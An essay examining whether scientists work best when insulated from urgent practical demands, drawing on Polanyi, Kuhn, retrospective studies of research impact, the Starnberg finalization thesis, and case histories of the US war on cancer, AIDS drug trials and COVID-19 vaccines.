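The chemist Michael Polanyi gave a reason for leaving scientists alone that does not rely on Kuhn's comparison between professions. He was arguing against scientists on the left who admired Soviet planning. One of them, J. D. Bernal, wrote what became the standard statement of their views, *The Social Function of Science* (1939). Polanyi was a leading figure in the Society for Freedom in Science, which about 30 scientists formed in 1940. The society had over 130 British members by 1944, and they held that nobody could or should plan pure science.

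In "The Republic of Science" (1962), Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a very large jigsaw. They will do best if they all work in sight of one another, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. No supervisor could direct them as well, because the supervisor would have to know what each of them can see from where they sit, which changes with every new piece.

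Polanyi argues that specialists each know a little about which problems have recently become solvable, and that no committee could gather all of this knowledge before it went out of date. Even a planner with excellent values could therefore choose badly for lack of this knowledge. Polanyi's argument is a better answer to Kitcher than anything in Kuhn, because it gives people who care only about useful results a reason to let scientists pick their own problems.

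Polanyi's jigsaw comparison doesn't show that outsiders should have no influence, since somebody can ask a group to begin with one corner of the picture without telling anyone where to put the pieces. Nor does it rule out Bernal's proposal, which was fairly moderate as Douglas describes it. A central agency would distribute money partly according to scientists' own estimates of what their fields needed and partly according to urgent public needs. Polanyi also made the stronger claim that the prospect of useful applications cannot turn research away from its "internal necessities". Isenson's results are hard to square with that claim, because 61% of the advances his teams identified came from work that aimed to meet the needs of a specific system.

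Polanyi's comparison of science to a jigsaw puzzle also works only if everyone can tell when a piece fits. People who share a paradigm usually can, but members of rival schools may disagree about what the picture is, in which case one person's success does not show the others what to try next. Polanyi's case for autonomy is therefore weaker for a field without a paradigm, although a planner who knew no more than the researchers would not do better.

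Not everybody accepted that scientists deserved such freedom at public expense. In 1886 the physician John Shaw Billings wrote that it is one thing to seek one's own pleasure and another to be proud of it. In *Science: The Endless Frontier* (1945), Vannevar Bush gave American taxpayers a more practical reason to pay for basic research, calling it "scientific capital" that would eventually lead to new products and jobs. From the 1960s, several groups of researchers tried to check this claim against the historical record.

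### Tracing useful results back to their sources

These researchers started with something useful, such as a missile or a heart operation, and traced the earlier work that had made it possible. They did not test the insulation thesis, because they did not compare how fast different fields solve problems or record which problems had looked solvable at the start. Their results bear on the claim that scientists who ignore practical demands will meet those demands better in the long run.

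The Department of Defense's teams examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two naval mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. For each one, they looked for science and technology that its predecessor had not used. They then interviewed engineers and traced each new idea to its originators. They counted "events", each defined as a novel idea together with the work that first tested it. They found 710 and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

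The results were awkward for Bush. Of the events, 61% were aimed at a specific system, and over 85% of the technological events took place after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Only a handful of events counted as basic science, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). Basic research done to solve an assigned problem was used in a weapon after about nine years on average, whereas some research without such a purpose took 20 years or more. Improvements seldom came from one great discovery, since a new weapon typically combined a hundred or more advances that would each have made little difference alone.

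The design made basic research look less useful than it was, partly because the teams ignored everything before 1945. A discovery from the 1930s would not have counted, however much the Hound Dog missile, developed between 1956 and 1959, depended on it. Isenson said that the weapons depended on the whole of earlier science and that his findings did not measure its value. He also doubted that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor while looking for a smaller amplifier.

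Another weakness was that the teams gave every event equal weight. The transistor, one of the few events they credited to basic science, counted as one of 710, or 0.14% of the total. The teams also traced only research that somebody had used, so they could not say how often targeted projects failed. The figures therefore do not show that a targeted project was more likely to succeed than an untargeted one.

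The first account of the findings, in 1966, caused controversy among government agencies and science journalists. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that the dispute may have changed the content of the final report, published three years later.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in American universities, had an obvious interest in the question when it commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES. TRACES followed the origins of five innovations as far back as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. It sorted the events behind them by whether the research had a practical mission. In all five cases the origins lay in research without such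 a mission, which accounted for about 70% of the events and was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

The two studies contradict each other less than their headline figures appear to. If basic research is most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation, most of the basic research behind a missile finished in 1959 would date from 1929 to 1939, years that the Defense Department's teams excluded.

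Tracing inventions further back has its own bias, though. Nearly every invention depends on some earlier discovery made out of curiosity, so the share of curiosity-driven work tends to rise as researchers go further back. The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argues that later studies might need longer and longer periods to reach the same conclusion about basic science. It also points out that the innovations in TRACES were mostly civilian, whereas missiles and aircraft build on technology that is already highly advanced. Five innovations are also too few to support a general percentage.

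In medicine, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known study of this kind in 1976. They took the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years and asked which discoveries led to them. With the help of consultants, they examined 4,000 articles and judged about 2,500 essential, according to *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), a post by the animal research advocacy group Speaking of Research. They reported that 62% of the key articles came from basic research and that 41% of the essential articles had no clinical orientation when written.

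If both figures describe the same set of articles, then at least 21% of the articles were basic research by people who had a clinical problem in mind. These researchers were doing what Stokes admired in Pasteur. Science lobbyists have often used the 62% to argue for leaving laboratory scientists alone, but much of that 62% may be work by scientists who were paying close attention to patients.

Jonathan Grant of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues later examined Comroe and Dripps's method. *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reports their conclusion that policymakers could not rely on the result. It depended heavily on Comroe and Dripps's own judgement of which articles were essential and which were basic. They also began with successes, as the others had, and nobody knows how many equally basic articles from the same years led to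 no clinical advance.

Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided that problem in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) by starting with 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health and tracing which ones later contributed to a patent. Their data therefore include research that led nowhere. About 10% of the grants produced a patent directly. About 30% produced an article that a later patent cited, which suggests that most of the practical benefit comes indirectly, through other people who read the research. The three found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and its chance of leading to such a citation.

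A patent is a rough sign of usefulness. Many patented compounds never become drugs, and a better way of nursing premature babies may never be patented. The agency also exists to improve health, and it funds basic research in biology because its officials expect medicine to benefit. Even the most basic grants in the study therefore came from a funder with a practical purpose, and the data don't show how their recipients compare with scientists whose funder had none.

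## Whether urgent problems keep a first paradigm from forming

The American medical researchers whose grants led to patents could draw on well-tested theories in chemistry and biology, so their record is little guide to how a practical purpose affects a field that has no accepted theory. Kuhn's comparison of natural scientists with doctors and engineers has the same limit, since he was explaining why sciences that already have a paradigm move so fast.

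Someone might still extend Kuhn's reasoning to young fields. If researchers who choose urgent problems solve fewer problems, a field where nearly everyone chooses that way may never produce the solved problem it needs to become a mature science. Urgency would then do more harm to a young field than to a mature one, which at least has a paradigm. Kuhn does not make this argument in his passage on insulation, and some of his remarks elsewhere in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* count against it.

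### The argument from urgency

The argument can be put in five steps:

1. A field gets its first paradigm when somebody solves a problem in a way that most of the field accepts as a model for further work.
2. Researchers rarely find such a solution unless the problem suits the tools they have.
3. Researchers who choose problems for their urgency disregard whether they have suitable tools.
4. So in a field that chooses its problems for their urgency, researchers will rarely find a solution that can serve as a model.
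5. So such a field is unlikely to get a first paradigm.

The last two steps follow from the others, so a critic has to reject one of the first three.

Kuhn used "paradigm" in two main senses, and the claim that a paradigm begins with a model solution is plausible in only one of them. Kindi (2017), in *Paradigm*, explains that Kuhn separated the two in 1969. He called a concrete achievement that guides later research an exemplar, and the wider framework of shared beliefs and models a disciplinary matrix. A young field can have part of a framework without an exemplar. The electricians before Franklin all assumed some version of the mechanical philosophy of their day, yet they formed rival schools. It therefore makes sense to ask where exemplars come from.

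However, a new field does not always have to find its own exemplar. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn makes an exception for fields like biochemistry, which arose when mature specialities divided and recombined. Biochemists inherited solved problems from chemistry and biology, so they could take up an urgent question at once with some idea of how to answer it. The argument from urgency applies best to fields with nothing suitable to inherit.

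Kuhn's remarks on hard problems in mature sciences give some support to the claim that model solutions come from problems that suit the tools. In the eighth chapter, *The Response to Crisis*, he notes that scientists are often willing to wait, particularly if other parts of their field offer plenty of problems. Physicists knew for a long time that Newton's theory gave the wrong speed for sound, but they did not doubt the theory. The answer came unexpectedly from experiments on heat done for a very different purpose. Newton's theory also gave slightly wrong predictions for Mercury's motion. That error disappeared only with Einstein's general theory of relativity, although it had played no part in the crisis that led him to the theory. Someone who urgently needed either answer could have spent a lifetime on it without success, because the means of finding it came from work on other problems.

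A young field cannot use tractability as a guide in quite the same way, because its members, whatever their motives, have no paradigm to assure them that a problem has a solution. If they ignore urgency, they will choose problems out of curiosity, habit or convenience, which may not be better guides. The early researchers who collected facts almost at random were under little pressure to be useful by a certain date, and the lack of pressure did not help them much.

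People without a paradigm can still judge tractability in a more modest way. An experimenter in 1730 could see that a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff and that anyone could repeat the experiment at almost no cost. Lightning, which set fire to buildings, was an urgent problem that turned out to be electrical, but nobody could produce it at will in a workshop. The claim about tools is therefore reasonable if "suits the tools" means only that researchers can run an experiment, repeat it and learn from the result.

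A deadline gives people an extra reason to avoid problems they cannot solve in time, so the claim that people in a hurry disregard their tools is too strong. Suppose they score each problem by multiplying the value of a solution by the chance of finding it. An urgent problem worth 10 units with a 5% chance of success scores 0.5, and a smaller problem worth 2 units with a 60% chance scores 1.2. They will choose the smaller problem unless solving the urgent one is worth more than 24 units. Urgency outweighs tractability mainly when the stakes are so high that even a slight chance of success seems worth taking.

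But a deadline does change how much a model solution is worth. Most of a new paradigm's value comes from the research it makes possible. Suppose solving a third problem would be worth only 0.2 units in itself but another 5 units through the research that followed over the next 30 years. With a 60% chance of success, this problem scores about 3.1 for a researcher who can wait but 0.12 for one who needs results within three years. The second researcher will prefer the urgent problem, even though the chance of solving it is only 5%.

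A sensible person with a deadline will therefore pass over some of the problems that are most likely to give the field a paradigm. The objection does not defeat this version of the argument, but this version applies only to urgent problems that have deadlines. A chronic disease is urgent because people die every year that it lacks a treatment. Yet people will still have the disease in 30 years, so a researcher who cares about them has good reason to value a solution whose benefits come slowly.

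### What the crafts gave to young sciences

Kuhn thought that technology had often played "a vital role" in the emergence of new sciences. Early researchers could easily collect only common observations, but medicine, calendar making and metallurgy supplied facts that nobody would have discovered casually. A metalworker, for example, may spend years learning how ores behave at high temperatures because customers want the metal, and few people would go to that trouble out of idle interest.

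Facts from the crafts were seldom enough, though. Kuhn calls the collections that Bacon's followers made "a morass". A collection of facts about heat might include how hot and cold substances behave when mixed, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which remained too complex for any theory for some time. The compilers also left out details that mattered. Hardly any early account of electricity mentions that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it, because the writers thought the bounce was mechanical. The compilers seldom had the time or the tools to check what they wrote down, so they included effects that nobody can now confirm.

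Kuhn allows that facts gathered without a guiding theory occasionally led to a first paradigm, as in ancient statics and geometrical optics. More often, somebody needed at least a rough theory to decide which facts to follow up. He doubts that anyone exploring nature at random, without the idea of an electrical fluid, would have invented the Leyden jar.

Science's debt to the crafts shows that practical needs can help a young science, but it does not refute the argument from urgency, which is about where model solutions come from. The crafts supplied facts, and the people who used those facts were free to ignore the craftsmen's problems. For example, an astronomer can study a calendar maker's records of the equinoxes without having to deliver a better calendar by next year.

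Kuhn's 1968 encyclopedia article "The History of Science" bears on the same question. According to Nye, it mentions the sociologist Robert Merton, whose dissertation gave a social and economic account of science in seventeenth-century England. Merton attributed the success of English science partly to Puritanism and partly to the interest of Bacon's followers in practical arts and trades. If he was right, practical interests brought people and attention to several sciences while they were young.

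The trades may have helped science in general without producing its paradigms. Newton's *Opticks* gave the study of light its first widely accepted paradigm, which Kuhn traces to the concepts, phenomena and techniques of earlier schools. Those schools drew support from philosophical ideas about what light is, such as the view that it consists of particles coming from objects. They do not seem to have been competing to meet a practical need.

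### Acute problems and the calendar

Kuhn also says that paradigms gain their status because they are better than their rivals at solving a few problems that researchers have come to regard as acute. This might seem to favour choosing urgent problems, because even a neat solution to a problem that nobody cares about will not draw people away from their own schools. Researchers who chose problems only for their tractability could solve many of them and still have no paradigm.

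But a problem can be acute for researchers without being urgent for anybody else. For example, Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar won over electricians, though no one outside the field was waiting for it. Among the early successes Kuhn lists in the same passage, Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions had obvious practical uses, while Maxwell's mathematical treatment of the electromagnetic field solved a problem that mattered chiefly to physicists.

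An outside need can make a problem acute. In *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn says that an anomaly with no obvious theoretical importance may provoke a crisis if it blocks applications of particular practical importance. His example is astronomy. By the sixteenth century, astronomers had tried for a very long time to remove the remaining errors from Ptolemy's system, and Kuhn suggests that these errors helped to cause a crisis because they got in the way of calendar design and astrology. Such errors do not always lead to a crisis, and physicists tolerated the ones concerning Mercury and the speed of sound.

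Astronomers had had a paradigm since antiquity, so the calendar did not help anybody find a first one. The case is still somewhat useful because Kuhn thought that research during a crisis closely resembles research before the first paradigm. In both periods researchers disagree about the rules, but in a crisis their disagreements are narrower and clearer. The calendar case shows that an outside need can direct attention to a problem that turns out to matter for theory.

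A problem can get more attention and still take a long time to solve. Kuhn says that considerable time passed between astronomers first realizing that Ptolemy's system was failing and the appearance of a new paradigm. He says that as more of a field's best people work on a resistant problem, they tend to produce more and more modified versions of the paradigm, each partly successful and no two quite alike, until hardly anybody agrees on what the paradigm is. Copernicus complained that the astronomers of his day were like an artist who takes the hands, feet and head from different models and ends up with a monster. In Kuhn's view, this confusion eventually makes room for a new paradigm. In a young field that already has several schools, the same rush of attention could just create more schools.

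Kuhn says that a crisis can end in three ways. The old paradigm may handle the problem after all, a new paradigm may replace the old one, or scientists may conclude that nobody can solve the problem yet and leave it to a later generation with better tools. Researchers who believe that a solution will be useless after a certain date do not have the third option.

### Outside goals before and after a theory matures

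In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, working in Starnberg, Bavaria, built on Kuhn and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to give a more systematic account of when outside goals can direct a science. They called the process finalization, from the Latin *finis* (end or purpose), and argued that many fundamental sciences go through three phases.

In the exploratory phase, no theory is strong enough to organise the field. Researchers analyse and classify all kinds of problems, and competing theories grow out of that work. Chemistry before Lavoisier and genetics before the discovery of DNA's double helix were in this phase, and the group thought that neurobiology and cancer research still were. Outside problems can coincide with scientific interests in this phase, though somewhat by chance, and the field then gains money and institutions. Later, a strong theory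 determines which problems matter and in what order. In the last phase the theory is mature, and outside purposes can again guide research, including further development of the theory.

*Finalization in Science* (2011), which reissues a 1983 English collection of essays by members of the group, describes mature theories as "closed", meaning that only a major change to their whole structure could still improve them. The group held that society may then appropriately direct research that scientists had previously directed themselves.

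On this account, Kuhn's insulated science belongs mostly to the middle phase, and outside goals are a normal part of a science's early life. That is rather weak evidence against the argument from urgency. Chemistry and genetics did mature, but they might have done so sooner with fewer outside demands. The group could also identify them as successes only afterwards, so they have the same weakness as studies that trace a useful invention backwards. A fair test would include fields that worked on outside problems for a century and never found a theory.

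The thesis provoked an often bitter dispute in Germany between 1976 and 1982. Opponents published a collection in 1976 whose subtitle attacked ideologically planned research, and one of its essays presented the choice as one between freedom and finalization. They defended scientific autonomy much as Polanyi had against Bernal. They mostly objected to what governments might do with the idea, which doesn't show that the three phases are wrong.

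A philosopher also objected in 1982 that the group had not shown any theory to be closed, or complete in an interesting sense, and so had not shown that a science must reach a certain internal state before outsiders can steer it. If that is right, officials cannot tell from a theory that the time for outside direction has come. The group could answer that a closed theory may still be false. Newton's mechanics, for example, resisted improvement by small changes, and Einstein replaced it as a whole. But then people could confidently call a theory closed only after its replacement had arrived.

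Kuhn held a simpler view of finished theories. He thought very few had ever seemed to solve all their problems, and his example was geometrical optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines. Such theories, he says, soon stop producing research problems and become tools for engineers. On that view, outside goals direct lens designers, but hardly any theory is left for those goals to direct. Kuhn and the Starnberg group disagree about old sciences, but both thought that young sciences had benefited from outside concerns.

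### How urgency hinders and helps a young field

Urgency probably does most harm when it makes researchers change problems often. The inventors of the Leyden jar kept studying conduction although their theory could scarcely explain attraction and repulsion. A sponsor who demanded an account of attraction within the year might have stopped them. In a mature science, a paradigm gives researchers confidence that they are on the right track, and Kuhn says that after Franklin the electricians used their new equipment more stubbornly than anybody had before. Without a paradigm, researchers need another reason to persist. An outside need can provide one if it stays the same for decades, but not if it changes with each year's news.

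Outsiders can also divide a field's standards further. Writers on optics before Newton already argued with members of other schools as much as they studied light. If government officials also want a method that works by next year, while theorists want to know why it works, a solution that satisfies the officials may not interest the theorists, and the field will not adopt it as a model. Outsiders may also reject the partial successes from which paradigms usually start. Someone who needed a complete account of electricity by a certain date might have called Franklin's theory a failure because of the repulsion it left unexplained.

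Real failures are also valuable to a young field, and people in a hurry are likely to waste them. Kuhn quotes Bacon's remark that truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion. A researcher who states a definite view and turns out to be wrong shows others which assumption to change, provided somebody records what they tried and why they expected it to work. In *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn describes how a scientist facing a fundamental anomaly first isolates it, then pushes the existing rules as hard as possible to see exactly where they break down. This takes time, and a team with a deadline will often start its next attempt instead. A sponsor paying for a solution may also see little point in a long report on why an attempt failed.

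Despite these drawbacks, an urgent need gives people something to agree about. Without one, each school can treat whatever its theory fails to explain as secondary. If a town had needed to send a charge along a wire, the early electricians who put off studying conduction would have found the delay harder to defend.

Facts can be important in practice without being useful to a theory. The warmth of a dung heap helps gardeners grow early vegetables, but theorists of heat could not yet explain it. Experiments that mixed hot and cold substances revealed more but had no such obvious use. A shared practical need can therefore bring a field's schools to the same question, but they still have to find a part of it that their experiments can answer.

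Urgency also attracts money and people, and a field may need only one good exemplar. Suppose 20 researchers choose problems carefully and each has a 2% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Now suppose a public alarm raises their number to 200 but makes them choose problems less carefully, so that each has only a 0.5% chance. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the hurried field does better. This calculation assumes the researchers succeed or fail independently. If most of the newcomers take up the same fashionable approach, they will tend to fail together, and the extra people will help much less. It also assumes that other researchers will recognise a good solution when somebody finds it, which members of rival schools often don't.

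Finally, practical work can give a field a test that does not depend on any school's theory. Metalworkers with different ideas about heat can all see whether the ore has melted. Such a test helps people who dispute one another's foundations, but only if the result comes soon and is easy to see. A field that exists to prevent a future disaster may face all the pressure of a practical problem but get very little of this help.

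## How medicine chose problems under pressure

Doctors who disagree about the cause of a disease can still count how many of their patients die, just as the metalworkers could all see whether the ore had melted. But Kuhn doubted that a cure for cancer was a puzzle, and the American campaign against the disease tested that view fairly directly. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in how researchers tested drugs, which bears on Kuhn's claim that scientists work faster when only colleagues judge them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a great many researchers took up the same urgent problem within weeks.

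### The search for a human cancer virus

In December 1971 President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, more money and broad authority to plan a national programme. The act's most hopeful supporters had promised a cure by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). The NCI's budget rose from $181 million to $378 million during the physician Carl Baker's three years as director, The Cancer Letter reported after his death.

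A central part of the plan was a hunt for viruses that cause cancer in people. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus could give chickens tumours, but few researchers followed him until 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross had given mice leukaemia with an extract containing a virus. In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, Baker compares the excitement that followed with one of Kuhn's paradigm shifts. The official aim was to find out whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. The NCI set up a special programme on leukaemia viruses in 1964. Over the next 15 years it spent more than $6.5 billion, in 2017 dollars, on virus research intended to produce a cancer vaccine, according to *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*, an MIT News article about Robin Scheffler's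 history of the programme.

Baker's comparison with Kuhn is too generous. Scheffler told the Cancer History Project, an online archive, that he searched the medical literature, annual reports and testimony to Congress for a discovery or consensus that justified spending so much, and found neither. For every advocate of human cancer viruses, he could find several prominent sceptics. The virologist Macfarlane Burnet, for example, saw no proof of a link. Proof was hard to get because the usual method was to infect a healthy subject and see whether the disease appeared, and nobody could infect people with a suspected cancer virus. Many doctors thought studying causes distracted from surgery and drugs.

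The programme's managers argued from urgency instead. Baker liked to stand up at meetings and count how many people had died of cancer in the previous two, three or four minutes. He and his colleagues said that with so many people dying, the country could not wait for scientists to agree that a virus existed before it prepared to make a vaccine. They borrowed planning methods from the Defense Department and the space agency, and worked on every stage from discovery to mass production at once. Many people compared the programme to the moon landing, and Scheffler says that in that case it was "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Polio gave the managers confidence, because a charity's aggressive campaign had produced a vaccine much sooner than most experts predicted, but polio researchers already knew that a virus caused the disease.

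This is close to Kuhn's example of a jigsaw puzzle with pieces mixed from two boxes, except that nobody could tell in advance whether the pieces matched. The managers chose the problem because it was important and assumed that it had a solution.

They also decided how scientists should work on it. The NCI relied mainly on contracts, under which the government specifies the work, rather than grants, under which scientists propose their own projects and other scientists review them. In the 1973 fiscal year it spent $42 million on 131 virus contracts and $7 million on about 100 grants. Scientists complained so much that the institute's advisory board asked a committee under the molecular biologist Norton Zinder to investigate. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* reported in March 1974 that the committee wanted the programme to continue but to move most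 of its research to grants and include more scientists. According to a document from that June (Cancer History Project, 1974), the programme's managers answered that the comparison was misleading because the government was already paying for more than a thousand other cancer grants.

### From chicken viruses to human genes

The programme never found one virus that causes all human cancer, and none exists. Several viruses cause particular cancers, and together they account for about one case in six. Researchers identified most of them late in the programme or after it, including a leukaemia virus in 1980 and, in 1983, two papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer.

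The most important result came from researchers asking a smaller question. Harold Varmus started work on tumour viruses in San Francisco in 1970. In *How Tumor Virology Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology*, Varmus (2016) recalls that he knew little about cancer and doubted that most human cancers were infectious. He wanted to know whether changes in genes could cause cancer. Nobody could then pick out one important gene from the many thousands in an animal cell, but some tumour viruses had only a few genes, at least one of which could make a normal cell cancerous. He therefore thought that studying these viruses was the only feasible way to find a cancer gene.

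Varmus and Michael Bishop worked on the virus that Rous had discovered. The virologist Peter Vogt had isolated a mutant form of it that could still multiply but no longer caused cancer. Varmus and Bishop's group made radioactive DNA copies of the normal virus's genes and removed every piece that matched the mutant. The remaining pieces corresponded to the missing cancer gene, which virologists later named *src*. In 1976 the group reported that this DNA also matched DNA from healthy, uninfected chickens and several other birds, and they later found matches in mammals.

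The virus had apparently picked up the gene from a normal cell. This suggested that cancer can start without a virus, when something damages or overactivates one of a cell's own genes. It also explained how radiation and certain chemicals could cause cancer, since both alter genes. Researchers soon traced other viral cancer genes, called oncogenes, to normal cells, and by the mid-1980s they had found mutated versions in several human tumours.

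Kuhn's account of problem choice fits this work well. Varmus had learned to match strands of DNA and RNA while studying bacteria at the National Institutes of Health, and he saw that he could ask a similar question about a chicken virus. His group could make the necessary DNA copies using reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that Howard Temin and David Baltimore had each reported in 1970. His mother's cancer gave him a personal reason to care about the disease, but he did not choose the experiment for that reason.

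It is less clear how much credit the urgent programme deserves. MIT News calls the discovery of oncogenes a direct result of the NCI's funding, and Scheffler thinks the link between these viruses and cancer genes would probably have taken much longer to find without it. Baker's history says the programme paid for standard cell cultures, virus stocks, antibodies and safe laboratories, which researchers could not buy in the quality or quantity they needed, but Baker is defending his own work. Abir-Am (2020), in a review of Scheffler's *A Contagious Cause*, notes that the money might have done more good in clinical research or in the search for environmental causes. The argument cannot really be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the money had been spent differently.

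This history begins with a plan, unlike the studies that traced missiles and heart operations back to their sources, so we can compare what the planners expected with what they got. They expected a vaccine within a few years, but the work produced a theory of cancer that first led to an effective treatment about 25 years after the *src* experiment. In 2001 doctors reported that imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein made by one faulty gene, was highly effective against early chronic myeloid leukaemia. The antibody trastuzumab, which acts on a protein that some breast cancers overproduce, came out of the same line of research.

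Funding for unplanned research also grew during the war on cancer. According to The Cancer Letter, NCI spending on grants rose from $72 million in 1970 to $217.7 million in 1974, when the institute was spending $95 million on research contracts. The 1974 total funded 2,019 grants at 367 institutions. The increase was partly a political bargain, since biologists were suspicious of the campaign and the institute needed their support. Benno Schmidt, who oversaw the campaign for the President, admitted that basic research outside the NCI had been cut. By 1976 critics were attacking the programme for spending both too little and too much on basic research.

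### Vaccines without a mechanism, and deaths since 1971

In 1978 the NCI's new director asked a group of eminent scientists to review the institute's work. Baltimore and Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, disagreed about whether a vaccine against that virus could prevent liver cancer. As Scheffler tells it, Baltimore thought researchers first had to understand how the infection caused the cancer. Blumberg replied that people had often developed vaccines without knowing how the virus caused disease. Baltimore ended the exchange by saying that even preventing every case of liver cancer in a part of Africa would not meet their mandate, which was to deal with cancer at home.

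Blumberg was right about the vaccine, which has become one of the most effective measures against any cancer. A vaccine developer needs to know which virus to target and whether vaccinated people avoid infection, and can leave other questions to other researchers. The exchange also shows how the institute's urgent goal narrowed what its advisers counted as a solution. The NCI had spent years looking for a cancer vaccine, yet a member of its review panel dismissed a promising one because the patients were in other countries.

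The American death rate from cancer kept rising for two decades after the Act and peaked in 1991. By 2023 it had fallen 34%, according to the American Cancer Society. The society's report *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) estimates that the decline has prevented 4.8 million deaths, largely because fewer people smoke, doctors find tumours earlier and treatment has improved. It expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026. Worldwide, the age-adjusted death rate fell 23.9% between 1990 and 2023, but the number of deaths rose 74.3% because the population grew and aged. In lower-middle-income countries the age-adjusted rate rose 16.6%, according to *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023*.

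Kuhn was right that curing cancer was not a puzzle. More than half a century of well-funded work has not cured the disease as a whole, partly because cancer turned out to be hundreds of diseases. But people made a good deal of progress by splitting the problem. Chronic myeloid leukaemia became a puzzle once researchers knew that nearly every patient had the same fused gene and that the gene's protein was an enzyme, since chemists knew how to look for compounds that block enzymes. Smoking was a different kind of sub-problem, because epidemiologists could show that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer without knowing what tobacco did to a cell. Persuading people to stop is hard, but it does not require a theory of cancer.

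Splitting a problem this way takes knowledge that a planner may not have at the start. In 1971 nobody could have planned a project to block the protein in chronic myeloid leukaemia, because nobody knew the protein existed. The managers did split the search for a vaccine into stages, but every later stage depended on finding a virus in the first.

### Patients as judges of AIDS research

American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981, and French researchers isolated the virus in 1983. The first drug, AZT, was approved in 1987. It slowed the disease for a while, but the virus soon became resistant. In 1996, about 13 years after the virus was isolated, doctors began using combinations of three drugs that could suppress it for years. Brian Gazzard, a London doctor who has treated more than 15,000 patients with HIV, writes in *30 years of HIV* (2014) that his work changed from helping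 people die with dignity to prescribing for a highly treatable condition.

The drugs came as fast as they did partly because earlier work on tumour viruses had made some of this extremely urgent problem tractable by 1983. HIV is a retrovirus, like the one that Rous found in chickens, and AZT blocks reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that Temin and Baltimore had reported 13 years before anyone saw HIV. Baker's history quotes Anthony Fauci, who led the American government's AIDS research, as saying that knowledge of AIDS came from people who had studied viruses and cancer genes many years earlier.

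Patients were less willing to accept the way researchers tested the drugs. In the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci describes the early 1980s system as very rigid. Patients could get an experimental drug only by joining a trial, each trial had strict rules about who could join, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then took several years to approve a treatment. He thinks this system had worked very well for other diseases but did not suit HIV, and that the activists knew it.

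The sociologist Steven Epstein wrote the standard history of the dispute, *Impure Science* (1996). According to the summary of his findings in *Randomised trials in context*, the activists supported trials in principle but objected to what they saw as an obsession with "clean data". Researchers preferred patients who had never taken another drug, because it was then easier to attribute any difference between the groups to the drug under test. Activists saw this as discrimination against people who had already tried whatever they could get. They also had a scientific point, since most people who would eventually use the drug would have taken others, and a trial that excluded such people might give the wrong answer for them. Dying patients who could get a drug only by denying earlier treatment also had a strong reason to lie, which would make the data unreliable.

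Researchers did change their trials, and this looks like a counterexample to Kuhn, because outsiders criticised a scientific community's standards and the research doesn't seem to have suffered much. Epstein emphasised the activists' political pressure, but *Virtual diversity* argues that they succeeded because they learned enough science to propose workable alternatives, and that the scientists they had opposed ended up congratulating them. On this account, the activists stopped being outsiders in the sense that matters to Kuhn.

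Scientists might never have listened to the activists without the protests, but the activists also needed technical knowledge to have much to tell them. They mostly challenged the choice of patients and the rules for access, and still wanted researchers to compare groups of patients and count what happened to them. Kuhn worried about outsiders overruling the profession on whether a solution is correct, and few activists asked to do that.

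These changes had drawbacks. A trial that admits people with different histories needs more patients to detect the same effect, because their results vary more. If anyone can get a drug outside a trial, fewer people may agree to join one and risk getting the comparison treatment. Faster approval also meant relying on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in the number of the immune cells that HIV destroys, and these signs can mislead. In the British and French Concorde trial, reported in 1993, patients without symptoms who took AZT straight away had higher cell counts than those who waited until they fell ill, but they did not live longer.

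Looking back, Gazzard judges the activists' role overwhelmingly positive, mainly because they forced the epidemic up the political and scientific agenda and kept it there. This is a stronger argument for letting outsiders influence which problems scientists work on than for letting them judge the solutions.

### COVID-19 vaccines and dexamethasone

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and by December regulators had authorised the first vaccine made with messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. That was very fast, but much of the research was already done. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported that a small chemical change to RNA stopped it from provoking an immune reaction that had made it hard to use as a medicine. By 2017 other researchers had learned to hold the spike protein of a related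 coronavirus in the shape it has before it enters a cell, which makes it a better target for a vaccine. Developers could apply this method to the new virus within days. Most of this earlier work had a medical purpose, as Pasteur's did, but no deadline.

By February 2021, every vaccine that had completed the last stage of testing had proved effective, while most of the treatments had failed, according to BioCentury's *What works, what doesn't and what's next for COVID-19* (2021). Both groups of researchers were equally rushed. Vaccine developers had good reason to expect that a vaccine against the spike protein would work, whereas many of those testing treatments were trying existing drugs with little reason to expect success.

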